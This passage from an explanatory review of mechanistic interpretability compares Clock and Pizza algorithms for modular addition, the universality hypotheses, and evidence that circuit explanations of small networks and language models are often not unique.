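The disc contradicts the strict version of the Clock that *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses, in which attention adds the angles before the MLP begins. It is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' broader account, in which the MLP forms some of the products. Their quadratic formulas describe neurons after ReLU, whereas the disc describes the neurons' inputs before ReLU. Applying ReLU to a simple neuron's input can create products of the two numbers' waves, so both findings can be correct. A disc at one frequency in Model B does not show what happens at the model's other frequencies.

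The 703 networks of each type are less decisive than their number suggests, because the training differed from the original experiments:

| | Zhong and colleagues' transformers | McGill group's learned-attention transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding length | 128 by default | 128 |
| MLP neurons | 512 by default | 1,024 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 90% |
| Pairs per training step | all training pairs | 59 |
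| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| Weight decay setting | 2 | 0.000025 |

The two optimizers apply weight decay differently, so the values in the last row can't be compared directly. The larger MLP may still matter. If stronger linear layers favour the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, doubling the number of neurons would push networks with learned attention towards it.

The McGill group's own results also show that the two types of transformer differ. In an appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they computed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and candidate answer instead of 100 random ones. The discrepancy between constant and learned attention was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference in their table. For distance irrelevance, the discrepancy was 0.208, which they label moderate. Yet the appendix text describes the two types as very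 close under all measures and both as "far from vector addition". The latter description is hard to reconcile with the claim that both form the vector-addition disc.

The large gap in gradient symmetricity doesn't prove that the networks run different algorithms either. Gradients describe how a network would respond to slightly altered embeddings that no actual input produces. Two networks could match in every value they compute for all 3,481 input pairs and still have different gradients. The gap in distance irrelevance is stronger evidence, because that measure uses only logits for real inputs.

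The same appendix reports that some first-layer neurons under learned attention receive a second-order term, a wave in a + b, as well as the simple one. The group concludes that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. On this account, attention does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires, but the MLP does most of it.

It is still unclear how Model B can have a disc at the input to its MLP and yet produce Clock-like logits. Part of the explanation may be the doubled frequencies that Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks, which make the logits of those networks depend less on a − b. The second-order terms from attention could have a similar effect. Removing each from Model B in turn and remeasuring distance irrelevance would show which of them hides the Pizza's pattern.

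## How far an explanation of one network holds for others

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job. In the weak version, the networks follow the same principles, but each carries them out with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. If the strong version is true, explaining one network explains the others. If only the weak version is true, researchers can use an explanation of one network to work out what kind of circuit to look for in others, but they still have to examine each network.

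### One family of circuits, many choices

To test both versions, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Each task uses a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse that undoes it. The network receives two operations and must output their combination. Addition modulo 113 is the same task as combining rotations of a regular shape with 113 sides. The researchers' main example was the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the result can depend on which reordering is done first.

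They proposed a single algorithm for all groups. It uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace the inputs a and b with their matrices.
2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined operation.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is the right answer.

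In modular addition, the matrix for a rotates the plane by the angle wa. Multiplying two rotation matrices produces the angle-addition identities. The algorithm's last step then gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score. The Clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm. Each frequency w corresponds to a different representation.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that every network used some version of the algorithm. The representations varied, however. When they trained 50 MLPs of the same design on the reorderings of five objects, with different seeds, most learned two representations, but some learned more, and the selection differed from run to run. Networks often learned representations with 5 × 5 matrices, although simpler ones with 4 × 4 matrices are enough for the task. Transformers learned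 fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues count these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

For modular addition, the evidence that every network used this algorithm does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The tests measure how much of the embeddings, neurons and output weights a few frequencies can explain, and both algorithms rely on a few frequencies. The tests also measure how much of the neurons' variance the product terms cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain, which averages about 12% in the MLPs and 17% in the transformers. But these terms would explain about 11% of the variance in a neuron that only adds a wave in a to an equal wave in b and then applies ReLU. Finding them after ReLU therefore does not show that the network multiplied the two inputs as the Clock requires.

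### Conflicting explanations of the same kind of network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on reorderings of five objects, added reorderings of six, and reached a different explanation. They found that almost every neuron responded to cosets, which for this task are sets such as all the reorderings that move a particular object to a particular position. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

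In their account, a typical neuron gives each input one of five values (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), depending only on the input's coset. The values for the two inputs add up to zero if the combined reordering belongs to the coset that the neuron detects, and to some other number if it doesn't. With five objects there are 25 combinations of object and position, and knowing which of them hold is enough to identify the answer.

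Unlike the matrix account, this account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would make a single neuron's output distinguish reorderings inside the coset from those outside it. With ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, the output fails to distinguish some of the reorderings outside the coset from those inside. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

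They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. If a network scores candidates by counting the cosets they share with the right answer, its logits correlate with the diagonal sums in the matrix algorithm, even if the network never computes those sums.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both explanations are incomplete. They found that the matrices rearrange a finite set of learned vectors. For one network trained on reorderings of four objects, these vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. This connects the two explanations, because each reordering of the objects also reorders the corners.

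To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For reorderings of five objects, the program ran three times faster than testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain useful guarantees from the two earlier explanations alone. This strongly supports their explanation of those 45%. For the others, the explanation may be wrong, or right but too approximate to give a tight guarantee.

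Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier design exactly, so the dispute was about how to explain one kind of network. Zhong and colleagues compared networks with different designs, so the discovery of the Pizza raised the separate question of whether two networks share an explanation. Evidence on that question does not settle whether one network has several valid explanations, or vice versa.

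### What the Pizza changes in the account of grokking

The Pizza is evidence that not every small network learns the Clock for modular addition. It does not refute Nanda and colleagues' analysis of their main network, where they traced some of the multiplication to attention heads. Their evidence from other networks is weaker because it rests largely on how closely the Clock's formula fits the logits, and a network that doubles a midpoint's angle, as the Pizza does, can also fit that formula closely. We therefore cannot tell from the fits which of those other networks, if any, used a Pizza.

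Zhong and colleagues did not test for the three phases of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' two progress measures track the key frequencies, not how the network multiplies, so a Pizza network could in principle go through the same phases.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks without attention on addition modulo 97 and saved each one when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs. At that point, accuracy on unseen pairs was close to zero. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights in the saved networks with perfect waves that had the same main frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks answered 85% of the unseen pairs correctly.

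The effect was larger in networks that never learned to generalize. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the final networks scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, while the rebuilt versions averaged 95.8%. Rebuilding networks with random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1%, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not account for the high accuracy.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already largely present at the end of memorization. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit forms before accuracy jumps, but Swaroop places much of its structure earlier, in the memorization phase. Both findings can hold if the frequencies and phases of the waves settle before their strengths do. Another of Swaroop's tests supports this. When rebuilt versions of the networks kept the strengths and offsets learned by the end of memorization, their accuracy fell to 37–63%.

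Swaroop's networks have no attention, so they are not evidence that circuits form as early in transformers. The choice of nonlinear function also matters. Networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, but rebuilding them in the same way gave less than 1% accuracy. Swaroop suggests that the tanh networks use a somewhat different algorithm.

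General accounts of the field do not always mention alternative algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability published by Barez, Wu and colleagues in November 2026, still describes a single "learned algorithm" for modular arithmetic, based on trigonometric identities, and does not cite Zhong and colleagues.

The survey by Barez and colleagues also defines the two kinds of universality differently from Chughtai and colleagues. In the survey, weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms even if their internal representations differ, and strong universality means that the representations converge too. If the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms, they are evidence against weak universality as the survey defines it. They are still compatible with Chughtai and colleagues' definition, because both algorithms place numbers on circles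 and score the answers with the same cosine. If the McGill group is right that the two are versions of one abstract procedure, they are compatible with weak universality under either definition.

### Several explanations of one network

Small networks make it possible to check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny MLPs on logical functions. One of these was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network for XOR had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways:

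- *Starting from the network.* They looked for sub-networks that compute XOR without error on their own, and then for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. Many sub-networks passed, and any given one had several consistent readings.
- *Starting from an algorithm.* They took two candidate algorithms and tested whether changing the network's internal values altered its output exactly as each algorithm predicts. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons.

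A perfect score on these standard tests therefore did not single out one explanation. XOR is an extreme case, because its four possible inputs offer few chances to rule an explanation out. Méloux and colleagues also note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that lets them do so may be enough.

Similar problems arise in language models, even though they offer far more inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a word-copying task. Each model read five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, with a mixed set added for comparison.

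The search removes connections between a model's components as long as the output barely changes, and the connections that remain are the circuit. Running it three times for each model and each set of words, with fresh samples each time, produced 75 circuits. Circuits for different sets of words contained different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were larger, which might suggest that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

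Further tests did not support that reading. The connections specific to one band also helped with words from the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were alone enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where separate parts handled the two rules.

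A common method of scoring a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. In the Pythia models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern described above.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disagrees that such circuits are interchangeable. When different defensible settings were used to find circuits for a single task in GPT-2 small, the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa 0.015), and the descriptions derived from them differed in 73.2% of pairs.

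Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined individual neurons instead of connections. The study gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from the first step alone. Two of the models then began their answers with the intermediate answer in 9 of 11 cases each, and the third did so in 8 of 10. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

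A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer Simba had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Yavuz identified these subsets from the models' scores and did not check them by generating text. There may be more alternatives, because neurons outside the chosen 12 could also work.

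The same groups of neurons also affected rephrased versions of a question but had much weaker effects on other questions. "Transfer" here means transfer to new prompts within one model, so the result doesn't show whether two models share a mechanism.

Another experiment in the paper shows that setting neurons to zero can be a misleading test of what they do. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital-city questions had almost no effect either. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular city.

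### What separately trained language models share

Separately trained models show more regularity, at least in simple components. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that focus on the previous token (a word or part of a word). He examined four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size, at 16 points during training.

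These heads appeared at similar times in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in how strongly each model's best head focused on the preceding token. In larger models, the heads appeared somewhat earlier and became more focused. Their position within the network was less consistent, especially between models of different sizes.

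This is evidence that some components recur across seeds, but the behaviour is very simple. Much of the 95% probably comes from one rise that all the models share. As Trott acknowledges, a head's attention pattern also does not show what the model uses that head for. Two networks could develop the same kind of head at the same time and still use it in different algorithms.

### Checking an explanation before applying it elsewhere

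Rival explanations often predict the same outputs for most inputs, so the most useful tests use inputs for which their predictions differ. To distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, researchers can compare the logits for inputs on opposite sides of a circle. If the explanations predict the same outputs for every normal input, researchers can change the network instead, as Stander and colleagues did by replacing ReLU with the absolute value.

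Researchers should also repeat the analysis on new networks, and vary more than the seed. Nanda and colleagues' extra seeds all seemed to confirm the Clock, and Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza when they changed the attention and the width. Seeds still matter, because they changed which representations Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned. Retraining a large language model many times is usually too expensive, but researchers can make some of these comparisons with sets of smaller models, such as the Pythia seeds.

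The results should include the number of runs that fit none of the proposed explanations. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. A reader who sees only the clear cases would overestimate the chance that the next network uses the Clock or the Pizza. The 45% figure from Wu and colleagues is similarly useful because it measures how often the explanation met a fixed standard.

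Finally, researchers who extend a claim to other networks should specify what is meant to be the same across them. Trott lists five possibilities: what a component does, when it develops, where it is, how it interacts with other components, and how it is arranged in the space of weights. For modular addition, "the network places numbers on circles" may hold for many networks, while "attention multiplies the two inputs" holds for fewer, and a list of key frequencies may describe only one.
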